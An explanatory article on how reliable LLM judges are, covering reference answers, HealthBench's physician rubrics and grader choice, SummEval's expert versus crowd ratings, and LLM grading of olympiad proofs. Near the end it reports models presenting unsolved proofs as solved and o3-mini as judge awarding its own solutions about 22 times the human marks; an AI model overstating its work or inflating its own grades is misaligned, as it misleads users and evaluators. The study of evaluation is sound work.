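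In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Kranti and Vajjala (2026) tested judges in three languages. They first measured each judge's knowledge of the task, then added the reference answer to the prompt and varied its position. Without a reference, the judges tended to score wrong answers too highly. Adding one reversed up to 85% of the verdicts in some settings. The changes generally agreed with human marks on a subset of the answers, so most were probably corrections.

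A likely explanation is that a weak judge doesn't solve the question and passes any answer that sounds plausible. The error rates in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) fit this. Without a reference, the small model Qwen3-8B accepted 58% of the wrong answers and rejected 22% of the right ones. Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger judge, accepted 11% of the wrong answers and rejected 31% of the right ones, which is closer to the errors a judge would make if it solved the question itself.

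### Stronger judges in 2026

Stronger judges have nearly removed the problem on questions they can solve. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested judges on JudgeBench. With no reference, Claude Opus 5.5 picked the right answer in 94.7% of pairs and GPT-5.6 in 93.1% when both could reason before giving a verdict. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6 scored 84.4%. Reasoning raised the small model Qwen3.5-4B from 65.6% to 84.0%, which again suggests that judging an answer depends largely on solving the question.

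Subramanian also tested 14 "decision models", which return a probability without writing any text and so can't work through a problem. Without a reference answer, they scored between 67% and 85%. When GPT-5.6 supplied one short reference answer for each question, 11 reached 90% to 93%, about the same as the best reasoning judges. A strong model can therefore solve each question once and leave the marking to cheaper judges, provided its answers are correct.

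The same problem arises when the strong model cannot answer the question either. Han and colleagues asked 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, a newer type of solar cell, such as what the median efficiency of a group of devices was. A program computed the correct answers from 45,441 device records. Six systems built on Qwen3-14B answered every question. Three judges then marked the 4,530 answers using the computed key, the material the systems had retrieved, or neither.

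| Judge | Kappa with the key | Kappa with retrieved material | Kappa with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.11 |

The retrieved material hardly helped Opus, because it contained at most eight passages, too few to confirm a median drawn from hundreds of papers. Reasoning couldn't have supplied the missing data either. This is a harder test than BFF-Bench, where an expert can answer the questions using the information in them and general knowledge of finance.

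Opus's average score would not have revealed the problem. With neither the key nor the retrieved material, Opus put average accuracy across all systems at 23.0%, close to the true 20.4%, because its false accepts and false rejects largely cancelled out. But it overrated the best system, which queried the database of device records directly. Opus accepted 47% of that system's wrong answers and put its accuracy at 66.4% instead of 52.6%. Both Qwen judges gave first place to a system that had no access to any papers and got only 4.2% of its answers right.

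With stronger judges, the problem therefore shifts to harder questions, which benchmark builders look for. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, admitted only questions that leading models had failed, so without a key, a judge of similar ability would be least reliable on them. The problem also arises with questions that don't look difficult. Some of the solar-cell questions asked for a single value from a single paper, and without the key Opus accepted 35% of the wrong answers to them. Such papers report results for many devices, and a figure for the wrong device looks as plausible as the right one.

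## HealthBench: medical answers marked against doctors' checklists

When a parent asks what to do about a child's fever, many different answers are good, and some of them start by asking how old the child is. An expert can't write a single answer key for this, as they usually can for a finance question with one right figure. OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025 to score such open-ended medical answers. Physicians wrote a rubric for each of its 5,000 conversations, and GPT-4.1 checks the candidate's answer against each criterion separately. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. A later grader also reached the physicians' level of agreement, but its scores for the same candidate model were quite different from GPT-4.1's.

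### From criteria to a score

The rubrics contain 48,562 different criteria, and 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries helped build the benchmark, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Most of the conversations are synthetic. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a language model generated them with guidance from physicians, who then wrote the criteria for each one.

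Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for errors and risks. Most criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34, called consensus criteria, apply to many and cover critical behaviour such as recognizing an emergency. About 39% of criteria concern completeness and 33% accuracy, according to the documentation of an open-source version, Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*. The rest cover awareness of context, communication and following instructions.

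The score for one conversation is

score = points of all criteria met / sum of all positive points

In this invented example, a user writes that their 71-year-old father has taken his blood pressure tablet twice by mistake and feels fine. The candidate model tells the family to ring a pharmacist, lists warning signs in plain words, and suggests making him vomit.

| Criterion | Points | Met? | Points counted |
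|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the family to call a pharmacist, doctor or poison centre now | 8 | Yes | 8 |
| Asks which tablet he took and at what dose | 7 | No | 0 |
| Names warning signs that need an ambulance | 6 | Yes | 6 |
| Uses words a layperson understands | 4 | Yes | 4 |
| Suggests making him vomit | −8 | Yes | −8 |

The answer earns 10 of 25 possible points, or 40%. Without the advice about vomiting, it would earn 72%. An answer containing only that advice would score −32%. The benchmark score is the average over all conversations, and a negative average counts as zero.

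If the answer also says that the danger depends on the tablet, a strict grader will object that this isn't a question, but a lenient one may accept it as a request for the tablet's name, which adds seven points and raises the score from 40% to 68%.

### Checking GPT-4.1 against physicians

To test its grader, OpenAI had physicians mark the same answers. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) describes 29,511 cases from this data, each consisting of a conversation, an answer and one of the consensus criteria. The 186 physicians made 60,896 judgments and marked the criterion as met 77% of the time. In 94% of cases, exactly two physicians judged the answer.

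OpenAI measured agreement with macro F1. For each of the two verdicts, "met" and "not met", one first calculates

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

For "met", TP is the number of cases that both the grader and the physician marked as met, FP is the number that only the grader marked as met, and FN is the number that only the physician marked as met. The counts for "not met" work the same way. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the two F1 scores, so the rarer verdict counts as much as the more common one.

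In the first section's example, a human and a judge both passed 85 of 100 answers, both failed 5, and disagreed on 10. F1 is 170/180, or 0.94, for passes and 10/20, or 0.50, for fails, so macro F1, the average of the two, is 0.72. A program that passed everything would get 0.95 for passes and 0 for fails, for a macro F1 of 0.47.

GPT-4.1 reached a macro F1 of 0.709 when OpenAI compared its grades with every physician's label. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the test on 3,000 cases and got 0.707. If the grader marks as many criteria met as the physicians do, a score of 0.709 corresponds to about 79% agreement and a kappa of about 0.42.

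The physicians' baseline comes from scoring each physician in turn as if they were the grader, against the verdicts of the other physicians who marked the same case. The physicians' macro F1 ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 across themes. Borgohain and Mariathas also calculated that physicians disagreed in 30.0% of cases about seeking missing context, 25.8% of those about emergency referrals and 19.2% of those about hedging under uncertainty.

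### What physician-level agreement leaves open

Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases overall. When two physicians disagree, a grader matches exactly one of them. If every case had two physicians, they would match each other 77.5% of the time, while a grader that was right whenever they agreed would match about 89% of their labels. A grader could therefore match the physicians' labels as often as they match each other and still contradict both physicians on one in seven of the cases where they agreed.

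The standard a grader must meet is lowest where physicians disagree most, including in emergencies. Some benchmarks set an even lower standard. For example, *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) accepts a grader if its macro F1 is no worse than the lower quartile of the scores of the benchmark's three physician reviewers.

Cases where the physicians agreed make a better test of a grader. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026), a paper on a medical assistant for midwives in Zanzibar, reports results for several graders on 6,853 of the physician-labelled cases. The table covers only the cases with a consensus, and the physicians marked the criterion as met in 85% of those. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

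| Grader | Agreement | Met criteria marked met | Unmet criteria marked unmet | Share it marks met | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88.7% | 96.3% | 44.6% | 90% | 0.74 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.6% | 84.0% | 67.9% | 76% | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 70.1% | 81.9% | 62% | 0.64 |
| Program that always answers "met" | 85.2% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0.46 |

Maverick accepted more than half of the criteria that the physicians had marked as unmet, and GPT-5 rejected 30% of those they had marked as met. Some of GPT-5's rejections may have been correct, since a consensus usually means that just two physicians agreed. But as a grader, GPT-5 would give lower scores than physicians.

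Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in leniency between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. The remaining 82% depended on the particular case. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the user had left out information or phrased the question ambiguously, compared with 13.4% of cases where the only uncertainty was medical and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Fuller conversations might therefore reduce disagreement, but the difference between these groups explains only about 3% of the variation. No physician marked the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of the rest is chance.

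### Another grader, another score

In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) used Google's open model Gemma-4-31B as the HealthBench grader instead of GPT-4.1. They had it mark answers from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for which OpenAI had published scores at the same level of reasoning. They then had a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, mark the answers again. HealthBench's hard set contains 1,000 difficult conversations. Its consensus set contains 3,671 and uses only the consensus criteria.

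| Grader | Full set | Hard set | Consensus set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, as reported by OpenAI | 53.0% | 22.8% | 90.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 59.9% | 34.4% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 69.3% | 50.2% | 90.1% |

The score Gemma gave is 6.9 points higher than OpenAI's on the full set, 11.6 higher on the hard set and 6.4 lower on the consensus set. OpenAI graded answers from a different run of the model, but even its run with the most reasoning scored only 57.6% on the full set and 30.0% on the hard set, so Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues attribute the difference to the grader. Gemma and Qwen graded the same answers, but their scores still differed by 9.4 points on the full set and 15.8 on the hard set.

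Yet Gemma had passed the check against physicians. Its macro F1 on OpenAI's data was 0.698, compared with 0.672 for the physicians themselves.

Both can be true partly because the check covers only the consensus criteria. When *Does the Citation Matter?* graded 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews with HealthBench rubrics, 85% of the criteria were specific to one conversation. Those are the criteria on which Gemma is more lenient than GPT-4.1, and OpenAI's data contain no physician verdicts on them. So the check can't show whether 53% or 60% is closer to what physicians would have given.

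Like kappa, macro F1 doesn't show the direction of a grader's errors. In Ren's data, Maverick and gpt-oss-120b have similar macro F1 values, 0.74 and 0.70, but Maverick marks 90% of criteria as met and gpt-oss-120b only 76%. Scores add up those verdicts, so the two graders would give different scores.

A lenient grader raises scores more on hard questions because answers to them leave more criteria unmet. If we ignore penalties and treat GPT-4.1's verdicts as correct, a grader that accepts every met criterion and 15% of the unmet ones would raise a score of 53.0% to 60% and one of 22.8% to 34%. These increases almost exactly match the two shifts with Gemma as the grader. The score on the consensus set fell instead, so no single correction fits all three sets.

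Other graders narrow the spread of scores. Inspect Evals uses the small model GPT-4o mini, after finding no significant difference between three judges on the physician data. With this grader, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 22%, compared with a published 16%, and GPT-4o scored 32%, the same as its published score. OpenAI's o3 scored 50.5% on a sample of 250 conversations, compared with a published 60%. The gap between the weakest and strongest of these models shrank from 44 points to 28.5, as one would expect from a grader that makes more errors in both directions. On the hard set, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 20.5%, compared with a published 2%.

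Rankings vary less between judges than scores do. In *HealthBench-Psych*, Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) took the 610 HealthBench conversations about mental health and had three judges mark the same answers from 20 models. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave scores about 12 points higher on average than Claude Haiku 4.5, and GPT-4.1's scores were close to Haiku's. But any two judges disagreed on the order of only five to seven of the 190 pairs of models. *MedPsy* (2026) also found that three graders gave different scores but ranked its own models in the same order.

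Published scores can be reproduced with the original grader. Flathers and colleagues reran GPT-4.1 on the hard set and got 15.7%, close to OpenAI's 16%. But comparing a score from one grader with a published score from another can be misleading.

### HealthBench Professional and answer length

In 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional together with a chatbot for clinicians. The benchmark covers consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. It has 525 conversations and 1,135 criteria, or about two criteria per conversation, compared with about eleven in the original HealthBench.

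Longer answers have more chances to meet a criterion, so OpenAI introduced a length adjustment with this version. For an answer of ℓ characters with an unadjusted score s between 0 and 1, the adjusted score is

s − 0.0000294 · (ℓ − 2,000)

The length adjustment subtracts about 1.5 percentage points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds the same amount for every 500 below. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives scores with and without the adjustment for two leading models, neither using its thinking mode. Claude Opus 5 falls from 67.9% to 57.8%, and GPT-5.6 Sol from 62.4% to 59.1%, which reverses their order. AlpacaEval's correction estimates how much length helped each candidate, whereas this one applies the same rate to every answer. A warning about a drug interaction therefore incurs the same deduction as padding of the same length, though the warning may also earn points.

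*MDIA* (2026) urges caution about the adjustment and about OpenAI's role, since the company sells models that its own benchmark ranks. OpenAI published overall scores for its own and competing systems, but not the individual answers or the grader's verdicts. The paper's diagnostic system also received different scores from GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports a later comparison in which physicians wrote answers with unlimited time and internet access but no AI, and other physicians compared them with answers from several models. Across 3,500 reviewed responses, the panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above the physicians'. Using physicians as graders avoids the problem of an LLM grader, but OpenAI again tested its own product.

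### Disputed, bundled and local criteria

Critics also object to the rubrics themselves. *GAPS* (2025) argues that HealthBench doesn't explain why some criteria earn more points than others, or link its criteria to medical evidence. *Position* (2026), a paper on how medical AI neglects treatment outcomes, partly addresses this criticism. It used a language model, with manual checks, to compare the newer and much smaller HealthBench Professional with clinical guidelines. Of the 985 criteria that concerned medicine, the guidelines supported 881, contradicted 28 and didn't address 67. For the other nine, they noted a lack of consensus or evidence. The comparison didn't test the point weights or the original HealthBench.

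*Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) used five language models to look for design faults in HealthBench Professional. A majority of the models judged that 56% of its criteria were too rigid or tested the wrong thing, and that 89% of its conversations lacked a criterion that the user's request implied. These figures are weak evidence, because the models seldom flagged the same criteria (their average kappa was between 0.08 and 0.30, depending on the fault) and no physician checked their judgments.

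Their experiment on bundled criteria is more convincing. Suppose a criterion gives six points for mentioning "at least one of" three side effects. An answer that names one gets all six. Dixit and Hosseini split such criteria into equal parts, so the same answer would get two points. They also split criteria that required "all of" several things, then had the same grader mark the same answers again. Scores for six models fell by 1.7 to 2.9 points under one grader and by 0.6 to 2.2 under another, but the ranking stayed the same. They acknowledge that the original rule wasn't necessarily wrong, since one side effect may be all the physician wanted.

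The effect reversed on MentalHealthBench, a newer set of 1,215 conversations from several of HealthBench's creators. Many of its bundled criteria are penalties, and an answer that makes one of three listed errors loses fewer points when each error is scored separately.

A criterion can also be right in one country and wrong in another. For *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) had Japanese physicians adapt 79 conversations and their rubrics to Japan, replacing, for example, foreign emergency numbers with 119 and American blood pressure categories with Japanese ones. On the changed criteria, 17.7% of verdicts differed from those under a plain translation, while grading again changed 7.3%. The average score across 18 models moved by less than three points, and Kendall's tau between the rankings from the translated and adapted versions was 0.82, so about 14 of 153 pairs changed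 order. A translated benchmark can thus give a plausible ranking while penalizing advice that is correct for the patient's country.

### Errors that no criterion mentions

Even a perfect grader can only apply the criteria it receives. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) took o3's answers to 500 HealthBench questions and had another model insert one medical error, such as a wrong dose or an invented study, into a copy of each answer. They used 13 types of error and graded the original and altered answers with the same rubric. Clinical reviewers read 117 of the pairs and judged in 80% of their reviews that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment.

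The most common result was a tie. If a tie counts as half, the original scored higher 60% of the time, where chance would be 50%. HealthBench Professional, which has shorter rubrics, was close to chance. Wrong doses and thresholds, which the clinicians agreed could matter, were among the hardest errors to catch with the rubrics. In one example, an answer with a hundredfold overdose got about the same score as the safe version.

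Changing the grader to Gemini 3.1 Pro or GLM 5.2 did not solve this, and ties remained the most common result. In the invented example about blood pressure tablets, a model could recommend a dangerous dose of another drug and still lose no points, because the only penalty concerns vomiting. The checklist would penalise that mistake only if the physician had foreseen it.

Farrow and colleagues added a criterion for each type of error. This caught 91% of the invented studies, but the grader also flagged real ones, especially those published after its training data ended. They also checked each claim against search results in 380 pairs that had tied on the rubric. This caught about 78% of the inserted errors, including many wrong doses. It also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers, but nobody had verified those answers, so it is unknown how many of the flags were false alarms.

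## SummEval: two groups of human raters, two verdicts on one judge

The physicians who checked HealthBench's grader often disagreed even though they shared a profession, and a judge's agreement with people can vary far more when the people come from different groups. SummEval contains 1,600 machine-written news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers rated separately. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, had one LLM judge score all the summaries. Its scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings, depending on which quality was rated, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. Someone who checked the judge only against the crowdworkers would think it useless, while the experts' ratings would make it look fairly good.

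### The experts and the crowdworkers

In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) collected summaries of the same 100 news articles from 16 systems. Each rater scored every summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities: coherence (whether the sentences build on one another), consistency (whether the article supports every statement), fluency (the quality of the individual sentences) and relevance (the choice of important content).

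All three experts had written about automatic summarization, two in conference papers and one in an undergraduate thesis. The crowdworkers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. To qualify, they needed at least 10,000 previously approved tasks, and they earned about $12 an hour.

Both groups had the same instructions. The crowdworkers rated once, but the experts did a second round, in which they could see each other's scores and rechecked any of their own that differed sharply. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement for several raters, was 0.49 for the crowdworkers. For the experts, it rose from 0.41 in the first round to 0.71 after the second.

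Three summaries of a story about a guard who slipped outside Buckingham Palace received these average scores:

| Summary | Consistency: experts | Consistency: crowd | Fluency: experts | Fluency: crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and well written | 5.0 | 3.8 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Has the incident "caught on a manhole cover" | 2.0 | 3.4 | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| Accurate, but contains "camera camera camera" | 5.0 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 |

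The experts marked each summary down for its particular fault, while the crowdworkers gave all three middling scores on both qualities. Across the whole set, Fabbri and colleagues found almost no correlation between the two groups' average scores. They used only the expert ratings to test automatic measures such as ROUGE.

### One judge compared with both groups

Narayanan used six sizes of the open model Qwen2.5 as judges. Instead of having the model write a score, Narayanan took the probability it gave to each digit from 1 to 5 and calculated the average. A judge that puts 60% on 4 and 40% on 5 gives a score of 4.4. These are the correlations for the largest model:

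| Quality | Judge with experts | Judge with crowd | Experts with crowd | One crowdworker with the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

Each crowdworker's scores predicted the others' fairly well, so the crowdworkers can't have been clicking at random. A weak judge doesn't explain the failure with the crowd either, because the experts' average predicted the crowd's scores no better than the judge did. Even a judge that copied the experts perfectly would have failed with the crowd.

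Larger judges didn't agree much more with the crowd either, and their average correlation stayed between 0.02 and 0.05 at every size. With the experts, the average rose from 0.13 for the smallest judge to 0.55 for the largest, which has 64 times as many parameters, although the third-smallest did worse than the second-smallest.

Fabbri and colleagues suggested that the crowdworkers let their overall impression of a summary influence all four scores. Narayanan found some sign of this, but the effect can't explain the gap. If the crowdworkers had been scoring overall quality, their overall scores should have followed the experts', but the correlation was only 0.07. The crowdworkers' scores were also almost unrelated to summary length.

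### Why correcting for noise doesn't help

Human ratings contain random differences between raters, which lower any correlation with them. Researchers can correct for this using the reliability of the ratings, which is the correlation one would expect between the average of this group and that of another group of the same kind and size. If two single raters have a correlation of R₁, the average of k raters has a reliability of

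R_k = k · R₁ / (1 + (k − 1) · R₁)

and the corrected correlation is the measured one divided by the square root of R_k.

On coherence, the reliability of a single crowdworker (R₁) is 0.49, so the average of all five has a reliability of 0.83. Correcting for unreliability in the ratings raises the judge's correlation with the crowdworkers from 0.030 to 0.033. The experts' average has a reliability of 0.79, and the same correction raises the judge's correlation with them from 0.57 to 0.64. Both groups' ratings pass the usual check for noise, and the correction slightly widens the gap between the judge's two correlations.

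The correction assumes that what the raters agree on is the quality they were supposed to rate. Suppose five people are asked to rate how well a summary is written, but all rate how interesting the news is instead. Their average will be very reliable, but it won't measure the writing. Agreement within a group can't establish validity, which is whether ratings measure what they are supposed to measure.

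Narayanan therefore calculated how much of the variation in the scores depended on which system had written the summary. It was 18% to 34% for the experts but only about 1% for the crowdworkers, which is what chance would produce, so the crowdworkers' ratings are no use for ranking the systems. The source article accounted for 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowdworkers' scores, compared with about 6% expected by chance. Narayanan concludes that they responded to something that all 16 summaries of an article had in common.

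Most of the crowdworkers' agreement remains unexplained. On coherence, about 83% of the variation in their average scores is reproducible, but the article being summarized accounts for only 13%. The crowdworkers must therefore also have agreed on many differences between summaries of the same article, but these differences had almost nothing to do with which system wrote the summary, how long it was or how the experts rated it.

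An error in the data could produce this pattern. If somebody had attached the crowd's scores to the wrong summaries of the right article, the crowdworkers would still agree with one another and their scores would still depend on the article, but the correlation with everyone else's scores would disappear. Narayanan confirmed that the data reproduced published agreement figures for each group, but such an error wouldn't change those figures. There is no direct evidence of one, and Narayanan looks for the cause in how the ratings were commissioned but hasn't been able to identify it.

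One possible explanation for the different verdicts is that the two groups followed different procedures. The experts revised their scores in a second round after seeing their colleagues' scores, so the comparison can't separate the effect of expertise from that of the second round. The comparison also doesn't prove that the experts were right.

The study tested judges from only one family of models, with one prompt, on one dataset, SummEval. Narayanan examined 13 datasets and found no other that allowed the same check on individual items, mainly because few have two identifiable groups rating the same texts. In machine translation, Freitag and colleagues had already found in 2021 that ratings by professional translators and by crowdworkers produced quite different rankings of the systems.

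### When more than one rating is defensible

People can also disagree because the question has several reasonable answers. A sarcastic comment may be toxic on one reading and harmless on another. Guerdan and colleagues call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Most rating tasks still make people choose one answer, but a task can instead let raters mark every answer they consider reasonable. The paper calls the marked answers a response set.

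In this invented example, people and two judges decide whether 100 comments are toxic:

| | 60 harmless comments | 20 ambiguous comments | 20 toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, one answer | No | No | Yes |
| People, all reasonable answers | No | Yes or no | Yes |
| Judge A, one answer | No | Yes | Yes |
| Judge A, all reasonable answers | No | Yes or no | Yes |
| Judge B, either way | No | No | Yes for 15, no for 5 |

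When everyone has to choose one answer, judge B agrees with the people on 95 of the 100 comments and judge A on 80. When everyone can give all the reasonable answers, A agrees on all 100 and B on 75. A website that wants to hide every comment a reasonable reader could call toxic needs to hide 40. Judge A would find all 40 and judge B only 15, but a website using the usual one-answer test would have chosen B.

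The single answers don't show the problem, because a "no" to an ambiguous comment looks the same as a "no" to a harmless one. Guerdan and colleagues prove that single answers determine the response sets only if the task lets raters record that several answers are reasonable, such as with a clearly defined "maybe".

The paper measures how raters handle ambiguity by the probability that a rater who chose the negative answer would also accept the positive one. In the example, this probability is 20 out of 80, or 25%, for the people and zero for judge A. For fluency in SummEval, it ranged from 10% to 53% among LLM judges, so models handle the same ambiguity very differently.

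Guerdan and colleagues compared nine commercial LLMs on 11 rating tasks. Choosing a judge by single answers gave results up to 31% worse than choosing one by response sets. On SummEval's fluency ratings, one measure based on single answers ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo highest, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo would have increased the error in that estimate by 28 percentage points.

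These figures rest on simulated human response sets, because the existing datasets contained only single answers. Guerdan and colleagues collected response sets from the LLMs, then varied the simulated raters' probability of accepting the other answer over the range they had seen in the models. The 31% therefore shows how much the choice of format could matter, and real raters might differ less from the judges. They suggest collecting both kinds of answer for a small sample of items and using them to adjust the rest. In the simulations, doing this with 100 items worked almost as well as having response sets for every item.

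Clearer instructions can also reduce disagreement. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), Nakamura, Tan and Yean classified 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, and had 13 LLMs and a group of crowdworkers classify the same texts by the same rules. Recent LLMs agreed with the three researchers about as well as the researchers agreed with one another. Texts that divided the researchers also tended to divide the LLMs and the crowdworkers. Clarifying a vague rule raised agreement both among people and between people and LLMs.

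The crowdworkers agreed with the researchers much less than the LLMs did, though the researchers had an advantage because they had prepared the rules. But unlike in SummEval, all the groups had trouble with the same texts. Response sets and better rules can help with that kind of disagreement, but would do little for two groups that consistently rate different things.

### Experts and lay raters in other fields

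The largest comparison of judges with different kinds of raters found the opposite of Narayanan's result. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 LLMs on 20 datasets with human ratings. On the datasets with graded scores, every model had a higher average correlation with non-experts than with experts. The paper suggests that non-experts may rely on surface features that LLMs also pick up, while experts apply stricter criteria, but calls this speculative.

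The two results don't directly contradict each other, because most of the survey's expert and non-expert ratings come from different tasks. For example, some non-experts judged whether a reply fitted a telephone conversation, while some experts scored translations from 0 to 100. The experts' tasks may simply have been harder for the models. In DICES-350, experts and crowdworkers rated the safety of the same chatbot conversations, and the type of rater made almost no difference. GPT-4o agreed with both groups less than chance would predict (kappa was −0.20 with the experts and −0.22 with the crowdworkers).

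Results varied much more between tasks. GPT-4o's kappa was 0.84 on one test of instruction following but averaged 0.28 across all the datasets with categorical labels. On SummEval, its Spearman correlation was 0.35, compared with 0.54 for the open model Mixtral 8x22B. Every model agreed with human raters more on text written by humans than on text written by machines, which is what judges usually score. Asking the models to reason first or showing them examples did not systematically improve their results.

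A smaller study, *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024), had different groups rate the same texts. The researchers wrote 25 requests for advice on diet and 25 on mental health. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo answered them, and GPT-4 chose the better answer in each pair. Ten dietitians, ten clinical psychologists and ten lay people for each field also chose between the answers.

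| Agreement | Diet | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |
| Experts with GPT-4 | 64% | 60% |
| Experts with GPT-4 told to act as an expert | 68% | 64% |
| Lay people with GPT-4 | 80% | 80% |
| Lay people with GPT-4 told to act as an expert | 76% | 76% |

GPT-4 agreed with lay people more than with the specialists, the reverse of the pattern in SummEval. Szymanski and colleagues suspect this is because companies train chatbots mostly on lay people's preferences. The paper reports the difference as highly significant, but the sample is small. All the figures for GPT-4 are multiples of 4%, which suggests they are shares of the 25 requests. If so, the lay people's lead is only four or five requests in each field, and telling GPT-4 to act as an expert changed the total by just one request.

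The written explanations help explain why the specialists disagreed with GPT-4. GPT-4 often rated the more detailed answer as clearer, while the specialists preferred short, simple advice that wouldn't overwhelm a client. They also pointed out dangers that GPT-4 tended to overlook. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it told the user what condition they probably had based on a couple of vague symptoms.

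## Mathematical proofs: right final answers with wrong reasoning

A mathematical proof is either valid or not, and experts who check one carefully usually agree. Checking takes skill and time, so most mathematics benchmarks mark only the final answer. In 2025 several groups had experts mark thousands of whole proofs and tested whether LLM judges could do the same. The best judges soon came close to human agreement on whether a proof was right, but studies from 2026 show that judges still accept many flawed proofs.

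### A right number from a false rule

Suppose a problem asks for the largest number of regions you can create inside a circle by marking five points on it and drawing a straight line between every two. A model counts the regions for one, two, three and four points, gets 1, 2, 4 and 8, and concludes that the number doubles with every new point. It answers 16, which is correct. But the rule is false, because six points give at most 31 regions, not 32. The answer passes when it is checked against a key that contains only the number 16, but a grader who reads the argument fails it.

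A proof problem has no final number to check. The first problem of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a contest for the country's best high-school students, asks for a proof that the digits of certain large numbers all exceed a given value. The question already states the conclusion, so every attempt reaches the same conclusion whether or not its argument is valid. Comparing attempts with one stored correct proof doesn't solve this, because another correct proof may use a completely different approach.

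Current LLMs can easily check a final answer against a key. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), a grader built on Gemini 2.5 Pro checked 800 answers to olympiad problems and agreed with human graders on 98.9% of them. But a correct final answer often comes without a valid proof. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), people read the solutions behind correct final answers to 112 competition problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 had similar final-answer accuracy, but requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini's score by 8% and o3's by almost 30%.

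### Eleven models at the 2025 olympiad

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, gave the six USAMO problems to leading models within hours of the problems' release and added newer models later. Each of the 11 models tried every problem four times. The four graders had all been on a national olympiad team or reached the final stage of selection for one. Two of them independently marked the solutions to each problem out of seven points, for a maximum total of 42. The USAMO publishes no official marking schemes, so the graders checked solutions posted on a mathematics forum and used them to write their own schemes. They practised on three problems from the previous year. They didn't know which model had written each solution, though the five models added later were not fully anonymous.

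The best total was 12.6 points, or 30%, from a version of DeepSeek-R1 released after the problems were public. Seven models scored below 5%. Human contestants usually know when they haven't solved a problem, but the models' answers almost always presented the problem as solved. Flawed logic was the most common fault, and the answers often generalized a pattern from small cases without proof, as in the circle example.

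Petrov and colleagues then had three LLM judges mark the same solutions. Each judge received the marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of a marked answer. The table shows seven of the 11 models. Its last row gives each judge's Pearson correlation with the human marks, calculated from the totals for all 11 models.

| Candidate model | Human marks | Claude 3.7 as judge | o3-mini as judge | o4-mini as judge |
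|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 15.2 | 18.4 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.3 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 23.3 | 21.3 | 15.9 |
| Claude 3.7 | 1.5 | 18.4 | 19.0 | 2.0 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 18.8 | 23.8 | 7.1 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 21.0 | 19.3 | 12.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 17.1 | 19.5 | 11.1 |
| Correlation with human totals | | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

The judge o3-mini put QwQ first and the human graders' top model ninth. It gave its own solutions nearly 22 times as many points as the human graders did. Petrov and colleagues suspect that QwQ did well because it often wrote simple solutions, which are easier for a judge to follow.

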